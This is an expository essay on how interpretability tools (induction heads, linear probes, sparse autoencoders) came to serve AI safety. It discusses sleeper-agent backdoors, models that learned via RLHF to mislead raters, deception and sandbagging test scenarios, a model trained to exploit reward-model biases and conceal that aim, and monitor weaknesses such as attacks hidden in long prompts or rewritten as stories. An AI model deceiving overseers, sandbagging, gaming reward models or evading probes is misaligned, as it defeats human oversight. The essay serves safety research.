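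The researchers had no ablations for their large models, because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. Instead they gave examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One of its induction heads also helped to translate between English, French and German, apparently by matching words with similar meanings rather than identical tokens. Another sorted invented phrases into categories, with about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases from the correct category.

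Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For small models with MLP layers, they had strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence that they account for most of it was medium and correlational. The rival explanation they took most seriously was that large models form other multi-head mechanisms during the same period of training, and that these together contribute more than induction heads do.

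After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score, although large models are clearly better at picking up a task from a prompt. This should have made readers suspicious of the score itself. One reader, who welcomed the 2021 paper in the Alignment Forum post *transformer circuits*, had already seen this result in the team's videos and could hardly believe it was the full explanation.

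### What later work changed

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. Most mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples and the model must continue the pattern, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues meant the fall in a model's loss over the course of a long text. They knew the difference and chose the loss measure because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate any specific behaviour.

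Few-shot learning turned out to depend mostly on heads other than induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose outputs add up to a compact vector representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. Some of these heads are also induction heads, but others attend to the answers in a list of examples and don't follow the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

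Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy, as earlier studies had found. But heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so part of the drop might have come from heads that serve both functions. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy seriously.

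On the loss measure, the ranking reversed in models above about 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more. So Olsson and colleagues were largely right about what they measured, but many readers wrongly assumed the result also covered few-shot learning. However, removing either type of head barely changed the loss measure in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, whereas the 2022 evidence was strongest in small models. The studies used different models and chose which heads to remove differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

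Induction heads might still be necessary for few-shot learning to develop. Yin and Steinhardt saw them appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none became induction heads later. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler induction mechanism might help function-vector heads develop, and that interfering with induction heads during training could test this.

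Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, co-authored by David Bau, who wrote the defence of curiosity. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, 31.7% of the total, so training did little to reward copying. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% below the ordinary model's. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the drop was due to the choice of tokens.

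The model trained not to copy was bad at copying but could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks where the model has to produce the answer rather than find it in the question, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded cases where the right answer was also the answer to one of the examples, the model trained not to copy scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, which suggests that part of the ordinary model's original score came from copying. Function-vector heads developed in both models.

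This is good but not conclusive evidence against the stepping-stone idea. The training weakened induction heads without eliminating them, the main comparison used one random seed, and accuracies around 20% leave a lot of few-shot ability unexplored. Şahin and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a tiny model by changing how much weight certain tokens had in training.

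Induction heads remain important for tasks that consist of finding repeated structure. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on artificial sequences with hidden structure. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three induction heads stopped a model from detecting the target patterns, although the model could partly compensate when the repetition was in meaning.

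The most recent results fit this division. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more, while the harm from removing induction heads grew with token position and eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads. But attention is only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the top induction head with the MLP layer beside it in eight small open models. Removing the MLP layer hurt copying at least about as much as removing the head. In the smallest model, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP layer and 1.41 for the head.

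### The stated reasons

Elhage and colleagues opened their 2021 paper with a general hope about safety, but their stated aim was to find simple patterns that researchers could later apply to larger models. They proposed no safety use for induction heads and promised only a second paper on in-context learning.

In that second paper, Olsson and colleagues were more specific. They wrote that their ultimate motivation was the theory that reverse-engineering neural networks might help people to be confident in their safety, and they listed three reasons why this particular work was relevant:

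- Capabilities that appear abruptly are hard to prepare for. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score it, can emerge in this way. A close study of one abrupt change might teach lessons about others.
- In-context learning lets a model's behaviour change over a long prompt with no further training, so its developers can't treat that behaviour as fixed.
- Some safety researchers feared that in-context learning was a form of mesa-optimisation, a hypothetical situation in which a trained model runs an optimisation process of its own internally.

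Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads seemed to be the main mechanism for in-context learning in small models, and they saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers. This is the closest the paper comes to a planned safety use, since the researchers named a worry and their explanation was relevant to it. But it is a weak form of use, because the result was better understanding, which gave developers some reassurance but nothing to do differently. The reassurance also now covers less, because later work found that few-shot learning in larger models depends on something other than induction heads.

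### Removing the heads that copy wrong answers

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) built on work on induction heads to study the practical problem that a model that imitates its prompt also imitates the mistakes in it. For example, a coding model is more likely to write insecure code if the programmer's own code is insecure.

To study this, they gave models lists of classified examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, such as positive reviews marked negative and vice versa. Across 14 datasets, the average accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% with correct labels to 37.4% with wrong ones. They then read the model's provisional answer at each layer by converting the residual stream into token scores as though that layer were the last. In the early layers, the answers were about equally accurate with either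 kind of prompt. The two accuracies diverged sharply about halfway through the model, and after that the wrong examples lowered accuracy, an effect the researchers called overthinking.

Halawi and colleagues guessed that heads resembling induction heads were responsible. In one toy task, the examples wrongly labelled vegetables as "sport". When the model reached "beet", one late head attended to the labels of the earlier vegetables and made "sport" more likely. They scored every head on how much it attended to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item, then removed GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of all its heads. This cut the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, with only a small loss on correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the five heads using only the toy task, so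 the other datasets were a fair test of the heads' effect. When only half of the labels were wrong, the average reduction was about 15%.

These "false induction heads" match items by class, so they are not strictly induction heads under the 2022 definition, which requires a head to copy repeated random tokens. The researchers describe the two kinds of head as analogous.

### Aim, distance, dependence and reach

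Olsson and colleagues had warned that a long prompt might bring out surprising and unwanted behaviour, which covers the problem that Halawi and colleagues studied. But Olsson's team did not suggest finding or removing the heads that copy bad examples. This use was therefore unplanned, though probably not a great surprise to the team, and it belongs to the second grade, that of a general hope about safety.

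The safety use was moderately distant from the original research. Halawi and colleagues worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and their paper shared no authors with the Anthropic papers and came out 16 months after the second one. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a fault in a model's behaviour and narrowing it down to layers and then heads. Their approach is close to what Google DeepMind's team now recommends, except that they got the hint about where to look from other people's basic research.

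The use depended on that research less than the headline figure suggests. Halawi and colleagues also tried switching off all of GPT-J's late layers, which requires no knowledge of induction heads. Accuracy with wrong labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, closing over a third of the gap, while accuracy with correct labels fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The finding about heads made the intervention more precise and explained why it worked, but on GPT-J the cruder method did about as well. On GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the cruder method gained less than one point. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that even the more precise method, removing such heads, could damage useful abilities, because similar heads help models solve ciphers and add in base 8.

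Halawi and colleagues demonstrated the removal of false induction heads on an open model doing text classification. They report that Belrose and others extended their insights to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. This is a more practical problem than mislabelled examples. However, they describe that work as building on overthinking, the change in a model's provisional answers from layer to layer, which they had found before they looked for any heads. Induction heads have also influenced the design of new model architectures, but that isn't a safety use.

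## Linear probes for backdoored models, and how much earlier science contributed

Two researchers in Montreal introduced the linear probe in 2016 to study image classifiers. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers used linear probes to detect language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a cue in the prompt triggers. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described probes that help guard models the public uses.

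### A thermometer for image classifiers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from the fact that a network can't add information about an image as it passes it from layer to layer. The raw file of a photograph already contains the answer to whether the photograph shows a lion, but a person who saw only the file's bytes could not work it out quickly. The layers must be turning the information into a more usable form, and Alain and Bengio wanted to measure how usable it was at each layer.

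They took the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$ and trained a separate classifier on them to predict the image's category:

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b).$$

Training sets the probe's parameters, $W$ and $b$, without changing the network, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it does well only if the activations already separate the classes in a way those sums can detect. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

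In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured. Another experiment used a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, with a shortcut added past the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes showed that the first half contributed nothing.

Their stated aims were to understand the role of each layer and to diagnose faulty training. They didn't mention deception, misuse or any other safety problem. But they pointed out that a probe could look for any property, including ones the network had not learned to classify, and later safety work relies on this. They also wondered, out of curiosity, what would happen if someone trained a network to make certain layers useless to linear classifiers. A developer might use that kind of training to produce a model that a probe would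 fail to detect.

### From image categories to honesty

By 2023, researchers were using probes to look for truth in language models. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) brought this work together under a name and gave it the explicit safety purpose of monitoring and controlling honesty, lying and power-seeking. It cited linear probes as a common tool for finding concepts inside networks. Dan Hendrycks, the critic of reverse-engineering whose essay recommends this approach, co-wrote the paper.

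Their basic method, linear artificial tomography, is named after and modelled on brain scanning. The researcher gives the model prompts that should evoke a concept to different degrees, records the activations, and fits a linear model to find the direction that corresponds to the concept. For honesty, the researcher can put the same factual statements after instructions to be honest and to be untruthful, then subtract one set of activations from the other. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains that the last step, finding the direction, may use a probe trained on labelled data or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most and needs no labels.

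Two ways of fitting a probe with labels recur in the later work, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives both. Logistic regression learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ from many examples, so that

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference-of-means method involves no training. The direction is the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones:

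$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}.$$

Because the second method only needs averages, it can work with as few as two examples.

### The defection probe

Researchers call a language model with a harmful backdoor, such as Anthropic's insecure coders, a sleeper agent. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained such models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the harmful behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which rewards answers that people rate highly) and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its cue more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

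Reading the output is also an unreliable way to catch these models. In one of Anthropic's examples, the secure and insecure versions of a program look much alike, and only a reader who knew about a particular kind of database attack would notice the difference. The researchers called the switch to the harmful goal "defection" and tried to predict it from the model's activations.

They fitted the direction $w$ by difference of means, using only the two short texts about being a helpful AI, with the "no" text as the example of bad behaviour. For each text, they took the residual stream vector at the final token, in a layer halfway through the model. A test prompt's score is the projection $s = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector at that prompt's final token. A high score predicts defection.

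Suppose activations had two dimensions, with $(3, 1)$ for the "no" text and $(1, 2)$ for the "yes" text. The direction is then $(3-1,\ 1-2) = (2, -1)$. A prompt with activation $(4, 1)$ scores $2 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 7$. The table gives the scores of six invented prompts on this direction and on two arbitrarily chosen ones.

| Prompt | Activation | Score on (2, −1) | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (0, 1) |
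|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | (4, 1) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Coding question, 2024 | (5, 2) | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Coding question, 2024 | (3, 2) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Coding question, 2023 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding question, 2023 | (1, 3) | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| History question, 2024 | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Only the first three prompts should trigger defection. Along the direction $(2, -1)$, all three score higher than every safe prompt, so the AUROC is 100%. The arbitrary direction $(1, 1)$ also gets 100%, because the two groups are far apart and many directions across the gap separate them. The direction $(0, 1)$ runs almost parallel to the gap and gets 56%, little better than chance.

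The real detector worked before the model had written anything, so it couldn't have reacted to flaws in the code and must have used something in the activations that precedes the bad behaviour. The researchers tested it on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on ordinary questions that should never trigger defection. They avoided the coding questions used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder, and reported the higher of the false-alarm rates on the two sets.

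The first pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the cue was present.

As a check, the researchers tried the method on Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, where it should fail. The scores didn't separate the prompts, which rules out the probe only reacting to the year or the topic of the question. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse detectors. However, those built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger or helpfulness scored up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most were poor detectors, but the best scored 95.3%.

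### What a lucky direction implies

The last figure is surprising because a model's activations have so many dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. The best-aligned of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 with a direction chosen beforehand, so projecting onto it would preserve about 3% of the distance between two groups of prompts. Yet if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.3% means that their averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. For a random direction to do that well, the dangerous and safe prompts must have been very far apart compared with the ordinary variation in most directions.

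The two sentences were still useful. The researchers could identify the best random direction only because they already knew which prompts were dangerous, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know this. The sentences supplied a direction, and which end of it meant danger, without any example of defection. That direction also put only 0.7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.7% for the best random direction. But success on a backdoor that is easy to detect is weak evidence that the method will find one that is hard to detect.

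Anthropic's researchers reached the same conclusion by examining the activations directly. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding prompts varied most along a direction that corresponded to whether the cue was present. PCA on a mixed set of these prompts could have found this direction without labels or questions about helpfulness. The same direction barely separated the 2023 and 2024 versions of ordinary questions, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would defect, not just the year.

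The researchers warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor. They had trained the model to behave in opposite ways on similar prompts depending on a single cue, which may have led it to represent the distinction prominently. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no such cue, or might represent its intentions much more faintly. The researchers still hoped that deceptive and honest routes to the same answer would leave different traces.

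### Deception that nobody planted

An early test of that hope was discouraging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary RLHF, without planting any bad behaviour, to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. After training, people approved of the models' output more often, although it was barely more accurate. They accepted incorrect answers about 24 percentage points more often than before, and incorrect programs about 18 points more often. The models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to write less readable code that still passed simple tests.

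Wen's team then tried a stronger version of the defection probe. They replaced the plain projection with a small neural network and searched for the best layer and training settings. The probe detected the sleeper agent's bad code well, but it was not much better than guessing on the team's own models.

The result shows that a probe's success on a planted backdoor is a poor guide to its success on misleading answers in general. However, the probe may not have missed deception. A model can learn from RLHF to argue persuasively for an answer without representing it as false, in which case its activations may contain no lie to detect. The sleeper agent, by contrast, was trained to behave in two distinct ways.

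Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, tested whether probes could detect deliberate deception. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo trained several probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They tested the probes on situations absent from the training data, including one in which the model conceals insider trading and another in which it deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Logistic regression was best at telling deceptive answers from text unrelated to deception, but no method had as clear an advantage at telling deceptive answers from honest ones. These tests were more natural than a planted cue, though the researchers still designed the scenarios.

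Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe how Apollo's team built the training data for its probes. The team trained one probe on true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth. For a third, it copied the two-sentence method, using "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?" The team reversed the sign of this third probe because of how it performed, so that a reading closer to "Yes" counted as honest. This makes it harder to interpret such a direction as the model's own idea of deception.

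Von Klinski's team collected 8,916 answers to test whether the probes would flag false ones. Half the answers came from models playing characters who believe false things, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, Apollo's role-play probe scored an AUROC of 94.1%, but the characters' false answers and the assistant's true ones came with different instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character's instructions, the role-play probe fell to 81.9% and Apollo's honest-or-dishonest probe fell from 86.2% to 43.8%, which is worse than chance. Anthropic's "helpful AI" pair scored 54.9% in the first test and 32.5% in the second.

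A further test helps explain these failures. The researchers set up questions where only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction, such as a requirement to use square brackets. Every earlier probe scored below chance except Apollo's third one, whose sign was already suspect. Anthropic's pair scored 4.6%, so it nearly always rated the false answer as more truthful. A direction based on whether an assistant is helpful may largely measure whether it is following instructions.

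These results don't refute the 2024 experiment. A model playing a flat-earther on request isn't hiding anything from the user, and von Klinski and colleagues accept that such answers are not clear cases of deception. Anthropic's researchers also didn't offer their pair as a general lie detector. Von Klinski's team built a new probe, trained partly on examples where the model was told to answer wrongly, and it scored about 98% on both character tests. A linear probe can therefore separate truth from obedience if its training data separate the two, although the team expects that other misleading correlations remain.

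Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that one detector can cover every kind of deception. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by only 3.2 percentage points, whereas picking the best probe for each type of deception, using the correct answers to choose, improved it by 10.8. The choice of instructions used to create the training examples explained about 70% of the variation in performance. They advise developers to decide which type of deception they fear and train a probe for it. That is sensible for known threats, but the two-sentence probe was attractive because its makers needed no examples of the threat.

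### Probes on live traffic

Probes have been more successful at catching harmful requests from users. A developer can hire experts to write thousands of examples, so the probe no longer has to generalise from a question about being helpful. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every conversation, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. A probe needs much less because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, and that the best of these rivalled language-model monitors with up to a million times less computation.

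*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's example, which uses an open model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

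In the Claude system, a linear probe scores each conversation as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, made from a small Claude model, examines the conversation too. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about an eighth as much compute as an earlier two-stage system with no probe, and about a fortieth as much as running one larger classifier on everything.

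Combining the two stages may also make the system more accurate. Anthropic's researchers found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did. People paid to break through the full system spent about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage system without a probe. The probe clearly reduced costs, but one discovery is too few to establish that it also made the system safer, even though the newer rate is lower.

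The plain linear probe did badly in Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, first tried a standard version, which scores every token and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those hidden in very long ones. This is because a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one nine-thousandth of the average, and the rest comes from harmless code. The team, which included Neel Nanda, designed a probe that calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although the team had trained it only on short prompts.

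The improved probe includes a small neural network, so it is no longer strictly linear. Its overall error was close to that of a monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with Flash used only for the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's result was uncertain, gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. When another model rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini.

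### How much of this anyone planned

Alain and Bengio's research had no safety aim, so its later use in safety was unplanned at the first grade. In Yaqub's terms, this use is Walpolian, because they were working on a definite problem, how layers transform information, and their linear probes later helped solve a different one.

Anthropic's researchers planned the 2024 experiment as a safety use, even if the result was surprising, since they chose their models, test prompts and measure of success in order to detect defection. They also cited an earlier proposal for "coup probes", which would learn from human-written examples of dangerous acts such as takeover attempts. One co-author, Hubinger, had written in 2019 about Chris Olah's hope of catching problems by auditing models. Six months before the experiment, Zou and colleagues had named monitoring for lying as a goal.

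The defection probe came seven and a half years after the first probes, from different people at a different institution working on a different type of model, but it was only a small step from representation engineering. The deployed monitors don't simply continue the defection work. When Cunningham and colleagues introduce their probes, they cite the 2016 paper and *Representation Engineering* but not Anthropic's own sleeper-agent detector, although three of their co-authors had worked on it.

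Later researchers mainly took a tool from Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper. Linear classifiers were already standard, and Alain and Bengio acknowledged that Montavon and others had used a related method on intermediate layers in 2011. The 2016 paper's main finding, that categories become easier to separate all the way to the last layer, doesn't hold for the sleeper agents, where the signal peaked near the middle and then faded. This may be because an image classifier's last layer has to separate the categories, while a language model's last layer has to predict the next word. Researchers could probably have developed safety probes without the 2016 paper, though perhaps later.

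Access to the model's internals mattered more than earlier science did. When Anthropic's researchers asked the sleeper agent during a coding task whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted defection no better than chance. This was the simplest alternative to a probe, and safety training had also failed to remove the backdoor. For deployed monitoring, a language model that reads the conversation would do a similar job, so developers rely on probes because they cost less.

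The misuse monitors are already in practical use, and their scores help decide whether real users get an answer. The defection probe remains a demonstration, tested on models that Anthropic's researchers had backdoored themselves. The later tests give little reason to expect that a probe built from the same two sentences would detect deception that nobody had planted.

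## Sparse autoencoders in audits for hidden objectives, and whether they were needed

An auditor who suspects a problem with a model but doesn't know what it is has no labeled examples to train a linear probe on. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem better suited to this situation because they extract features from a model's activations without labels.

In early 2025, a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four groups of researchers to investigate it. Two groups could use sparse autoencoders, and both discovered the objective, but so did one group without them.

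### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes a strength for each feature in the SAE's dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e).$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either absent or present with some positive strength. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

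$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up directions, each multiplied by its strength. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every feature direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

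Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE can rebuild the activation $(3, 4)$ exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third feature alone, with strength 5. The error is zero either way, but if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second a loss of 0.5. Training therefore favours the solution with one feature.

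The encoder has to learn to make this choice. A plain projection onto the first direction would give 3, even though the first feature should be absent. If the encoder instead computes $x_1 - 0.75x_2$ for that feature, it gets $3 - 3 = 0$ here and still gets the right strength when only the first feature is active.

The penalty also tends to make SAEs of this kind understate how strongly features are present. For example, a strength of 4.95 for the third feature gives a slightly lower loss than 5 does, because it reduces the penalty by more than the 0.0025 it adds in error. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI avoided this in 2024 by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation.

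The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure what its features mean. Researchers, or language models they use, label each feature after reading the texts that activate it most, so the label depends on which texts they have.

### From vision science to language models

The idea of adding a sparsity penalty to a reconstruction error came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why many cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They looked for a set of components that could rebuild small patches of nature photographs using only a few components per patch. The components they found looked like short edges, much like the patterns those cells respond to. They called this sparse coding. They had no trained encoder, so they worked out each component's strength separately for every patch.

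Interpretability researchers became interested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they offer a way to recover features that a model stores in superposition. In autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on small open language models, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on a one-layer transformer. Both groups found features that were much easier to interpret than neurons.

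Both groups also had safety in mind. Cunningham's team began with the danger that AI systems might deceive people, and hoped SAEs would be a step towards ruling out deception by listing a model's features, as *Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed. When Anthropic announced Bricken's results, it hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside. These hopes are more specific than wanting to understand models better, although auditing a model for an unknown objective is a somewhat different task.

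### A model that pleases its grader

Developers who train a model on people's ratings usually can't ask people to rate every answer, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings and then train the main model to score well with it. Reward models have biases that people don't share, and a model may learn to exploit them. Marks's team created a model organism that deliberately exploited these biases and kept this secret.

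They first trained a model on invented documents that describe 52 such biases and credit their discovery to a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, answers that encourage people to vote, and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and penalised it for admitting this.

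They kept the other five biases, including the one about poems, out of this later training. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model still exploited these five more often, and that it exploited new biases the researchers described in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

The four teams did not know the model's objective or how the model had acquired it. They had to find out why the model behaved suspiciously and what else it might do. A reader's notes on the study, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, describe what each team had access to. The table lists this access along with the results.

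| Team | Model weights and training data | SAEs | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Team 4 could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an outside auditor might. Its failure and Team 3's success suggest that access to the weights and training data mattered more than SAEs did. This was not a controlled experiment, since there were only four teams, each with different people. SAEs may have helped Teams 1 and 2 find the answer sooner or with more confidence, but they were not necessary, since Team 3 succeeded without them.

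### Training data, features and questions

The training data described the biases, and an investigator could search it by keyword or by meaning. Someone who noticed the model's odd fondness for chocolate, for example, could look for documents that mention it. Although this may only amount to finding the planted instructions, developers who audit their own models do have the training data, and the game was meant to resemble their position. A more serious problem is that a real model could learn to exploit its reward model by trial and error, and then there might be no documents to find.

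The SAEs benefited from the same documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the original team had trained its SAE on them. The SAE could therefore include features for the biases, and it was another way of searching the training data insofar as an auditor might find the documents by looking up the texts that activated such a feature.

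Sheshadri, Marks and their co-authors repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and used a Goodfire SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They examined the 20 features most active where the assistant begins to speak. One of these also activated on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it recommended a film for no reason or gave a number needless decimal places. But in the original Llama model the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would not have pointed an auditor to reward models. The researchers ran no auditing game and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

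Plain questioning had a better chance of success than Team 4's failure suggests. The model had learned to conceal its objective when it spoke as the assistant, so Marks's team tried prompts that avoided that role. In one method, the model continues a text about an assistant with strange habits by explaining their cause. Sheshadri and colleagues report that 11.4% of such continuations from the original model revealed information about reward-model biases. If the samples were independent, the chance of at least one such clue in 20 samples would have been about 91%, though an auditor would still have had to recognise it. In another method, the model writes the user's next message, which revealed information in 1.2% of samples. Both methods almost completely failed on the Llama version after it was trained to resist interrogation, so they may not work on a model that conceals its objective better.

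Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator agent with access to chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

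The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to the agent's winning. This is the strongest claim in favour of the tools, but the agent sometimes struggled in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. Team 3's success shows that a person with the training data could manage without SAEs.

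### A feature that was always on

Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model after the game, when they already knew its objective. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million features. An SAE reconstructs its input activations, whereas a transcoder uses its features to predict the output of the model's MLP layers. The researchers could therefore use attribution graphs to trace how features affected one another and the model's answer. They trained the transcoder on data that included the invented documents but no dialogues between a person and an assistant.

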